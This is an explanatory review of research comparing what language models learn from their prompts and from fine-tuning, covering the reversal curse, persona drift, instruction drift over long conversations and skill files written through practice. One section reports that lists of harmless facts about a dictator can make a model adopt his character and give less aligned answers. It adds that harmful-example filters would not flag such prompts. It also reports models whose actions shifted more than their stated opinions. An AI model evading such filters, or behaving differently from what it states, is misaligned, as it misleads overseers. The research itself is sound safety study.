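In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

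| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse. It also occurred in larger models, and it persisted when the training data included facts about other celebrities in both orders, from which a good meta-learner might have inferred that such facts can be reversed.

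GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not check how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

The reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. With "A is B" in its context, GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues also tuned a soft prompt on the facts, leaving the weights of Llama-7B unchanged, and the model still failed to reverse them. The failure therefore seems to depend on whether the fact is given as text or learned through gradient descent, not on whether the model's weights change.

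*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the reversal curse mathematically in a simplified model. One block of a weight matrix links names to descriptions, and another links descriptions to names. Training on facts in the forward order fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. When the fact is in the context, the model can attend to either end of the sentence when answering a later question, so it probably doesn't need a stored link in each direction.

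### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared how a model generalises from fine-tuning and from its prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of documents containing invented facts, and separately put the same documents in the prompt of the model without that fine-tuning. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because very long prompts made the model's answers worse.

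On reversed questions about the celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments, the model with the facts in its prompt got nearly every answer right. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names. It always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. So it had not only failed to learn the reverse link but had also learned which names can come last.

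To test other kinds of inference, Lampinen and colleagues invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects. They copied its structure from the real world but replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model learned about this world from 2,200 short articles.

| Test | What the articles contain | What the model must infer | Advantage of the prompt over plain fine-tuning |
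|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abme | Abmes include gruds | Clear |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Clear |
| Held-out category | Only which larger category something belongs to | Everything else that follows from that | Very small |

The result for held-out categories is odd, because those questions need much the same reasoning as the syllogisms. In the syllogism test, however, the model can use other facts about gruds as clues, whereas in the held-out test it has only one relevant fact. If the held-out test used only an eighth of the articles, some prompts may also have lacked that fact.

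Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals in this world, though it had failed completely with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can infer the answer from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can guess from the wings that eagles are birds, without reversing the first statement. The reversal curse is therefore most severe for isolated facts.

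The advantage of the prompt also shrank when the material was less natural. It was smaller for unconnected comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a preliminary test, the model also did worse on the celebrities when nonsense replaced their names, so the near-perfect score probably depends in part on realistic names.

In further preliminary experiments, the model had to learn a procedure instead of facts. The researchers invented "derivatoids", rules for transforming expressions that resemble the rules for derivatives in calculus. The model saw some combinations of the rules and had to apply other combinations. Prompting again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

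Fine-tuning could catch up with prompting if a model first wrote out what the training data implied. The researchers put the training set into a model's prompt, asked it for rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The additions state conclusions that were already implicit in the training set, so they contain no new information. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched prompting on the celebrity test and beat it on many of the other tests. The method is related to context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the weights.

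### Reversals in newer models

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Google DeepMind, repeated the comparison on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also trained the model to write every celebrity's name during fine-tuning, so that no name would be an unfamiliar output. Plain fine-tuning still failed on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each, so the preference for certain names can't have been the whole problem in the earlier study.

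The model was then trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. When asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled one name after another and compared each person's description with the question. This replaces a reversed question with a series of forward ones, which fine-tuning had taught it to answer. The method works only if the model recalls both the right name and the correct description. It did better than plain fine-tuning but much worse than putting the facts in the model's prompt.

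Reasoning helped more with syllogisms, where the model performed about as well as it did with the whole training set in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second invented world that the model had learned about but never practised reasoning about. Adding written-out conclusions for the first world did not help in the second. This qualifies the method's earlier success, because a developer would have to write out the consequences of every new set of facts.

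Models can reverse facts learned in pretraining more easily than facts learned from a small round of fine-tuning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 Wikipedia facts, in the article's order and in reverse. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point. Without written-out reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the article's order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from about nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model.

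Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store a link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence for that, because a model shown the possible answers can check each one in the forward direction, much as Gemini did with the free-diver. The original curse is also hard to describe as a failure of recall, since the right name was no more probable than a random one. Well-known facts have probably appeared on the web in both orders, which would explain the small gap in GPT-5 even if it cannot reverse what it learns.

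*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) supports this more cautious view. It examines training methods in which the model fills in hidden words in a sentence. These methods can overcome the reversal curse, but only if the hidden words include the one that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model's activations for a fact and for its reverse remain far apart, which suggests that it stores the two separately.

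### Equal accuracy, different errors

Learning from a prompt sometimes generalises no better than fine-tuning. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels. The model classified new pairs with similar accuracy whether it received the same examples, up to 200 per label, in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.

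With examples in the prompt, the model's dividing line tilted towards the diagonal, as if the model were partly classifying pairs by which number was larger. The line tilted less after fine-tuning. The order of the labels could also cause errors. When "Baz" and "Rud" alternated strictly, the model gave every pair it was tested on the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

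Confavreux and colleagues conclude that a prompt leaves the model more strongly influenced by pretraining. This fits the results on reversals. Tendencies from pretraining help when the answer follows by ordinary reasoning, as in reversing a sentence, but hinder the model when the rule is an arbitrary line.

Fine-tuning also collapsed the activations in the model's middle layers into two clusters, one for each label, whereas prompting kept much more detail about the individual numbers. The researchers suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuning on few examples sometimes generalises poorly. The biases also appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, although several of these newer models learned the task less well than Llama did.

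### Harmless facts and a harmful character

Because of associations learned in pretraining, a prompt can also affect a model's behaviour much more broadly than its author intended. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (February 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with harmless facts about a notorious dictator, such as his birthplace and taste in music, written as questions and answers in the first person. After about six facts, the model identified itself as the dictator half the time when they asked for its name, its parents' names and similar details.

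They also asked five questions unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to about 53, although none of the facts in the context described a political opinion or a harmful act. The exact size of the drop is unclear because the same post also gives scores of 20–30 for Llama with 32 facts.

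The five questions are rather well suited to the dictator persona, and on a broader set of 38, which included questions about daily life and science, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. The drop also depended on the model, as GPT-4.1 took on the dictator's identity about as readily, but its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80.

Three other datasets, which listed German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of character even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the character changes only when the facts point to someone who is well represented in the pretraining data. If so, this is task recognition applied to people, since the facts identify a dictator the model already learned about in pretraining.

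The researchers could also limit when the character appeared. They tagged the biographical facts and mixed them with untagged, ordinary assistant answers. The model then answered as the dictator when a question had the tag and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it did not. Moving the tag to the ordinary answers reversed this. The model had evidently learned from the context both the character and when to adopt it.

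A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine characters and thirteen models. The models identified themselves as the character half the time after 3 to 10 facts. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. A 2025 attempt to reproduce this effect with a prompt failed. Later prompts did produce broad misalignment, but Kim and colleagues point out that they did so only by demonstrating the undesirable behaviour itself. A filter that looks for harmful examples might catch such a prompt, but it would not flag a list of harmless facts, such as someone's favourite music.

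### Why the change is sudden

The share of answers in character does not rise steadily with the number of facts. It stays low, climbs quickly and then levels off, which makes an S-shaped curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this shape with a version of the Bayesian theory. In the two-coin example, each flip moved the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. In the new model, examples also add up as log-odds, but each one counts for less than the one before:

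$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers in character, $N$ is the number of examples and $b$ is the log-odds before any examples. The strength of the evidence is $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ determines how fast additional examples lose their force. Take some invented values, $b=-5$, $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of answering in character |
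|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 3 | 95% |
| 25 | 5 | 99% |

The log-odds rise by 2 in every row. In the first step this adds only four percentage points to the probability, but between four and nine examples it adds 46. The probability reaches one half where the log-odds are zero, at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

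or 6.25 examples with these values. A developer who tested this imaginary model with one example would find almost nothing wrong with it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as a certain type of person would answer them, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to its activations, much as others had inserted function vectors. By their account, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, which should move the S-shaped curve left or right. The curve moved this way over a moderate range of steering strengths. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting.

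An S-shaped curve alone would be weak evidence for this theory, because many processes produce one and the formula has several adjustable numbers. The steering result is more convincing because the theory specifies how the two influences should combine. But the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and it covers only a choice between two alternatives. It also can't predict which unrelated questions a character will affect.

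Berczi and colleagues found that the curve for their biographical facts fits the same formula. They argue that the model adopts the whole character, rather than a narrower reading of the facts, because a single person accounts for all the answers at once. If the model were still answering as an ordinary assistant, each answer would need a separate explanation.

### Is the model playing a part?

A reader who tried to replicate the dictator experiment noticed that Llama's replies often included comments on the exercise. One reply included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. The reader suspected that the model was following an implicit instruction to play a role, which would make the result much less surprising.

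Berczi and colleagues had seen the same behaviour and largely agreed, replying that a character induced through the context "is largely role-play". But they maintained that the model still takes on the character's typical behaviour, and that the difference from fine-tuning may be whether the model is "aware" of acting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the usual assistant is also a character, so calling the dictator role-play does not make it a different kind of process.

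Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for a difference inside the model using a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. They had Llama 3.3 70B role-play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and applied the probe to falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light.

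A prompt describing the character made the model identify as that character every time, but it hardly changed what the probe registered as true. Biographical facts like those Berczi and colleagues used also had little effect on the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character had only slightly more effect, raising the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Emergent misalignment, induced by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, raised the score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model also defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned on a character.

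These results support the role-play reading, with some reservations. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. The comparison also uses different statements, because the characters had outdated beliefs about science while the misaligned model had false beliefs about atrocities. Fine-tuning can also have a deeper effect than it did here. When a more elaborate method was used to train a character, which included having the model describe itself in that role, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time.

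It is less clear whether prompts generally have shallower effects than fine-tuning. In their reply to the reader, Berczi and colleagues mentioned early experiments in which fine-tuned characters went deeper. But in the later *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt produced a character at least as deep as fine-tuning did in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. A commenter doubted this, citing research in which the two methods differed considerably under adversarial questioning.

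Whether the model was playing a character makes little difference to a user who receives a harmful answer, but it matters more for predicting what else will change. If the context has only selected a character, the effects of the context should match what the model associates with that character, and the model's own factual knowledge should stay largely the same.

### Shifts from ordinary reading

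In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether everyday material that isn't designed to suggest a character can also shift a model's answers. They asked models 51 political survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and abortion, before and after giving them up to 80,000 words by or about figures with conservative or progressive leanings. In another condition, the models searched the web and read about these figures themselves. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool or another implied a political position.

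| Model | Stated answers changed after reading | Stated answers changed after web research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |

A model can give different answers to the same question even when its context has not changed, so the smallest of these figures mean little. For the conservative texts, though, longer reading generally led to larger shifts, a pattern that random variation would not explain. Deliberate argument had a stronger effect on some models. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions.

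Some of these changes may not be faults. A person who reads a long book on economic development may reasonably think differently about policy afterwards, and a model that no argument could persuade would be a poor research assistant. The difference between what a model says and what it does is harder to defend. After web research, GPT-5 changed hardly any of its stated opinions but about a tenth of its actions, so a developer who checked only its stated opinions would have missed most of the shift.

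## How long does an instruction hold within a conversation?

As text accumulates in a conversation, it can also weaken an instruction given at the start, an effect researchers call instruction drift. Suppose a user begins with "For the rest of this conversation, whenever you sort words, put an animal last", and twenty messages later the model puts "wolf" first. The conversation may have exceeded the maximum length, so the system cut off the beginning, including the rule. The rule may still be in the context, but the model can't recall it when asked. Or the model may be able to repeat the rule word for word and still not follow it. To distinguish the last two cases, researchers copy the conversation up to that point and ask for the rule in the copy, so that the question doesn't act as a reminder in the original.

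### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, the text a developer puts at the start of a conversation to set the model's behaviour. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less as the rounds went on. It also gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it had never been shown and must have picked up from the partner's replies. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

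Their explanation is attention decay. As with very long prompts, more text can leave less attention for each part of it. In LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Length alone therefore can't explain the decay, because if attention were spread evenly, the share would shrink with every new token. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers show that a language model's own words stay within a narrow range of directions in its activations, while a user's words can widen that range.

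Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation between attention decay and instruction drift. They tested a method that increases attention to the system prompt as the model writes, and it balanced following the prompt with general performance better than two alternatives. This doesn't show that attention decay causes drift, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it.

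One such cause is the conversation's own examples. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed the system prompt least often in longer conversations in which the user had contradicted it twice. The paper largely attributes this to earlier exchanges that reinforced the format the user wanted. Each answer in that format stays in the context and probably works like a demonstration. This would also explain how LLaMA2 picked up its partner's instruction.

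A character can drift in the same way, which is known as persona drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, both ended up in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they also influenced each other, though unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and passed on habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model assigned a persona may therefore drift toward its own habits or those of its partner.

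### An instruction given once

In an experiment in *DIAL* (2026), an instruction lost most of its effect after a single turn. The instruction asked a model to work a concept, such as superhero stories, into its answers, and the model then answered ten requests in one conversation. Other models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. When only the first message contained the instruction, the score was 1.44 at turn 1, 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10. Without the instruction, it was 0.16 at turn 10.

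The model appears to have been Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, so the result may not apply to stronger models. The drop at turn 2 may be partly reasonable, because a request in the first message can be read as applying only to the first answer. Other studies avoid this ambiguity by stating that the rule should last.

### Rules that a model can state but does not follow

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested lasting rules such as "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants", not single requests such as "Find a Spanish restaurant". In each conversation, the user stated one rule and then made related requests that did not repeat it. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the rule at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, and ran 125 checks on each model. When an answer broke the rule, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the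 model what the rule was.

| Model | Passed overall | Passed at turn 3 | Passed at turn 12 | Failures | Failures with the rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
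| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule, so forgetting was rarely the problem. This holds even without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounts for more than half the failures. But an answer that followed the rule still counted as a failure if it did not do what the user asked, so some of the 70 may not have broken the rule.

The study is also weaker evidence of drift than its title suggests. The average pass rate fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, and Gemini was already failing more than a third of its checks at turn 3. Most failures reflect difficulty applying a rule at all rather than a gradual loss of it.

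Pressure from the user matters more than the number of turns, according to *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026). Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget. Over six turns, the user asked them to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. In a comparison condition with the same number of turns, the user just wrote "Continue". The models scored about 0.3 points lower on keeping the constraints under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4.

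Every model could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but many final proposals still failed to meet at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the failure rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The judges disagreed because most failures were borderline. Opus classed 91% of the failing proposals as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters, who did not know which model or condition they were judging, found a clear violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The finding that pressure increases violations is therefore well supported, but the percentages for individual models are not, because they depend heavily on the judge.

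A solver, a program that checks logical constraints exactly, avoids the problem of disagreeing judges. Kawada (2026) used one to check answers to 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*. Each turn added one to three constraints, such as "Bob is not free on Tuesday", and the model had to give an answer that satisfied all the constraints so far. The system recorded the constraints and gave the model up to two more attempts when it detected an error. In at least 98% of the errors that remained, the recorded constraints were consistent with each other, but the answer violated at least one of them. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the four open models, fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10.

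Kawada describes this as forgetting, but the models were never asked to restate the constraints, and there is a simpler explanation. The problems add about 1.7 constraints per turn, so there are about 17 by turn 10. If a model satisfied each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others and of when the user had stated it, it would satisfy all of them with probability

$$0.95^{1.7}\approx 0.92 \text{ at turn 1}, \qquad 0.95^{17}\approx 0.42 \text{ at turn 10}$$

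These figures are close to the measured 93% and 40%, even though they assume that no constraint weakens over time. Real constraints interact, so the calculation doesn't rule out forgetting, but the decline alone isn't evidence of forgetting.

### Fifty turns and more

Models can become less accurate at following constraints over a conversation even when the constraints don't accumulate. *SEQUOR* (2026) contains 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. In some, the constraints stay the same throughout, while in others the user adds or replaces them. Accuracy declined over the conversation in every one of these settings.

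Zhu and Yuan found a much smaller effect when they tested six of their models, excluding Gemini, on rules about numbers, format and logic. The models passed 94.4% of checks at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 checks at each length, turns 12 and 50 differ by only three answers. All five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the answer, and the models could recall the rule every time. Models have difficulty counting their own words at any point in a conversation, so a program that counts them might help more than a reminder.

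Some models even improve over the early turns. In *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models followed a conversation for up to 60 turns and had to decide at each turn whether the user needed help, even if the user had not asked for it. Accuracy gives equal weight to the turns where help was needed and those where it wasn't, so a model that always stayed silent would score 50%.

| Model | Turns 1–4 | Turns 9–12 | Turns 57–60 |
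|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 89.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.7% | 80.5% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 59.5% | 60.8% | 61.5% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from an early phase in which they gather context. But Gemini's improvement came entirely from turns when the user needed help, where its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 92.7%. On the other turns, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 85.8%. Gemini may therefore have become more likely to offer help, which made it more accurate at first and less accurate later. The two models that held steady were not very accurate to begin with. The task tests judgement about the user as well as obedience to an instruction, so its results are only indirect evidence about drift.

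None of these experiments tested an agent working for hours under a written handbook. Such an agent would process far more text than a chatbot does in 50 turns, but much of it would come from tools rather than from a user asking for something else. The agent could therefore drift from its instructions more or less than a chatbot does.

### Reminders and corrections

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In the superhero example, putting the prompt in every message kept the score at 1.27 at turn 10, compared with 0.20 when only the first message contained it.

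Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Some models received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others received them only when the score had moved too far from its starting level. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

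| Intervention | Typical number | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when needed | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when needed | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

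The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when the interventions could first have an effect. By then the scores had already fallen considerably, so even the best method ended well below its starting point. Some of the decline may be realistic, since a real student might also mention fewer symptoms after describing them once.

Monitoring the conversation to decide when to send a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it led to more reminders. A monitor can react only after the persona has slipped. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. For the specific corrections, another model read the latest exchange and wrote a few sentences about which behaviours the student was showing too much or too little. The size of their advantage is uncertain because that model received the same questionnaire ratings that the researchers used to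 measure success, so the corrections were partly tailored to the test.

The effect of a reminder was also brief. When reminders repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points between ratings if there had been a reminder and fell by 5.2 points if there had not, though the second figure includes the early decline before any reminders.

Kawada's results also suggest that corrections should be specific. When an answer violated a recorded constraint, the system told the model there was a conflict but not which constraint was involved. After this feedback, Qwen3-8B corrected only 4% of these answers and gpt-oss-20b corrected 33%. In Kruthof's experiment, having models review the brief after turns 2 and 4 reduced failures in some models but not others.

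Zhu and Yuan found that repeating the current rule before each request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But when the user had replaced a rule and the system kept repeating the old one, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the system's record of the rule reduced this to zero. An assistant that repeats its instructions therefore needs a reliable way to detect when the user has changed them.

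### Training for long conversations

*DIAL* also tests an adapter, a small trained network that receives the instruction afresh at every token and adjusts the model's activations to fit it. The model's own weights stay fixed. Even with the adapter, the concept score fell from 1.55 at turn 1 to 0.69 at turn 10. Because the adapter doesn't rely on the model attending to a distant prompt, fading attention can't explain this drop.

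However, the adapter had been trained only on single exchanges. When the researchers added one to four earlier, unrelated turns to half of its training examples, most of the decline disappeared. On a measure that combines the concept with fluency and relevance to the request, the new adapter scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original fell to 0.75 by turn 10. Repeating the prompt in every message scored 1.34 at turn 10 without any training.

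The same training did not help a LoRA version of the method, which read the instruction from a line of text at the start of its first answer. This version lost the concept from turn 2 onward and scored 0.12 at turn 10, probably because the added turns came before the instruction, so the model was trained to follow a new instruction late in a conversation but not to keep following an earlier one.

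## Can a fixed model keep improving through text it stores?

Since a fixed model keeps nothing when a conversation ends, whatever it worked out can survive only as text. An agent that has spent an hour finding out how a company's database records prices could write that down, and a program could put the note into its next prompt. This gives a simple loop:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. The same model or another one writes down what the attempt revealed.
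3. The system loads that text into the prompt for the next task.
4. Someone tests the system on tasks it has not attempted before.

The model's weights are the same on the hundredth task as on the first, so any improvement is in the whole system of model and stored text.

### Earlier tasks in the same prompt

In the simplest version, earlier tasks stay in the context, so the model needs no file. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) gave a GPT-3 model up to five tasks in one prompt. In the first experiment, each task was a "machine" that turned a number $x$ into a number $y$ along a straight line, with a little noise. The model received five points from each machine, one at a time, and had to predict each $y$. GPT-3 had a strong bias towards rising lines with positive values, so the experiment used lines with slopes around −2 and intercepts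 around −100.

The error fell as points from one machine accumulated, which is ordinary in-context learning. It also fell from one machine to the next, which the researchers call meta-in-context learning. To find out why, they collected GPT-3's predictions for each new machine before giving it any points. At first it predicted rising lines. After two machines it predicted falling ones, and after three its predicted intercept had moved towards −100. In Bayesian terms, the earlier tasks had given the model a better prior for the next one.

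This was an easy test, because the intercepts had a standard deviation of only 1. After two or three machines, the model already had a lot of information about the fourth. It may have learned what these machines were like without getting any better at fitting lines in general.

In the second experiment, GPT-3 chose between two slot machines ten times in each of five casinos. The researchers measured regret, the points lost by not choosing the better machine. Regret fell within each casino and, much more slowly, from one casino to the next. After four casinos, GPT-3 did as well as a strategy of always choosing the machine that has paid best so far. Its estimates of the payouts also became more realistic. Before the first casino, it estimated that a machine would pay 545 points on average, and by the end it estimated 6.5. The true average was 0, but a player who always picked the better of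 two such machines would receive about 4.5, so some of the remaining error is understandable. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that GPT-3's strategy for choosing machines changed too.

### A skill file written through practice

Keeping every earlier task in the prompt eventually fills it. A skill file is a more compact alternative, a text of rules and procedures that the system adds to the prompt. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, introduced a method called Ctx2Skill that writes such a file for a single long document. They tested it on the 500 contexts of CL-bench, which include the drone manual. Several copies of a fixed model play different roles:

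1. A Challenger reads the document and writes five tasks, each with a list of checks for grading.
2. A Reasoner attempts the tasks with the document and the current skill file in its prompt.
3. A Judge marks every check, with no partial credit, as in CL-bench.
4. A Proposer studies the failed tasks and works out what knowledge was missing, and a Generator then adds it to the skill file.
5. A second Proposer and Generator study the solved tasks and edit a separate file for the Challenger, to make its next tasks harder.

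Five rounds produce five versions of the skill file, and the last is usually not the best. As the Challenger's tasks become more extreme, the file fills up with advice about odd cases. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of CL-bench's own tasks with the files from round 1, but only 14.7% with those from round 5.

To choose a version, the system keeps the worst failure and the easiest success from each round as test questions. It then scores version $i$ by

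$$\frac{h_i+1}{H+1}\cdot\frac{e_i+1}{E+1}$$

where $h_i$ is the number of the $H$ hard questions it solves and $e_i$ the number of the $E$ easy ones. Multiplying the two rewards balance. With five questions of each type, a file that solves three hard and three easy ones scores 0.44. A file that solves all five hard ones but only one easy one scores 0.33, although the total is the same.

| Model | No skill file | File written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
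|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Most of the gain came from practice. A file that GPT-4.1 wrote without attempting any tasks raised its score by 1.2 points, while one round of attempts and corrections raised it by 4.8. The full document was in the prompt in every case, so the file added no new facts. It probably helps by pointing out rules that the model would otherwise miss. In one context, a board-game rulebook was mixed in with unrelated documents such as a hospital cookbook, and the model had to answer alternately as a dragon and a wizard. GPT-5.1 passed all 15 checks with the file but only 5 without it, when it answered as the wrong character and misreported a tie.

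GPT-4.1 scored 12.5% when given files written for other documents, so about a quarter of the gain came from general advice and the rest from the particular document. Files written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1's score to 16.1%, almost as much as its own files did. What one model learns this way can therefore be passed to another, unlike a change to one model's weights.

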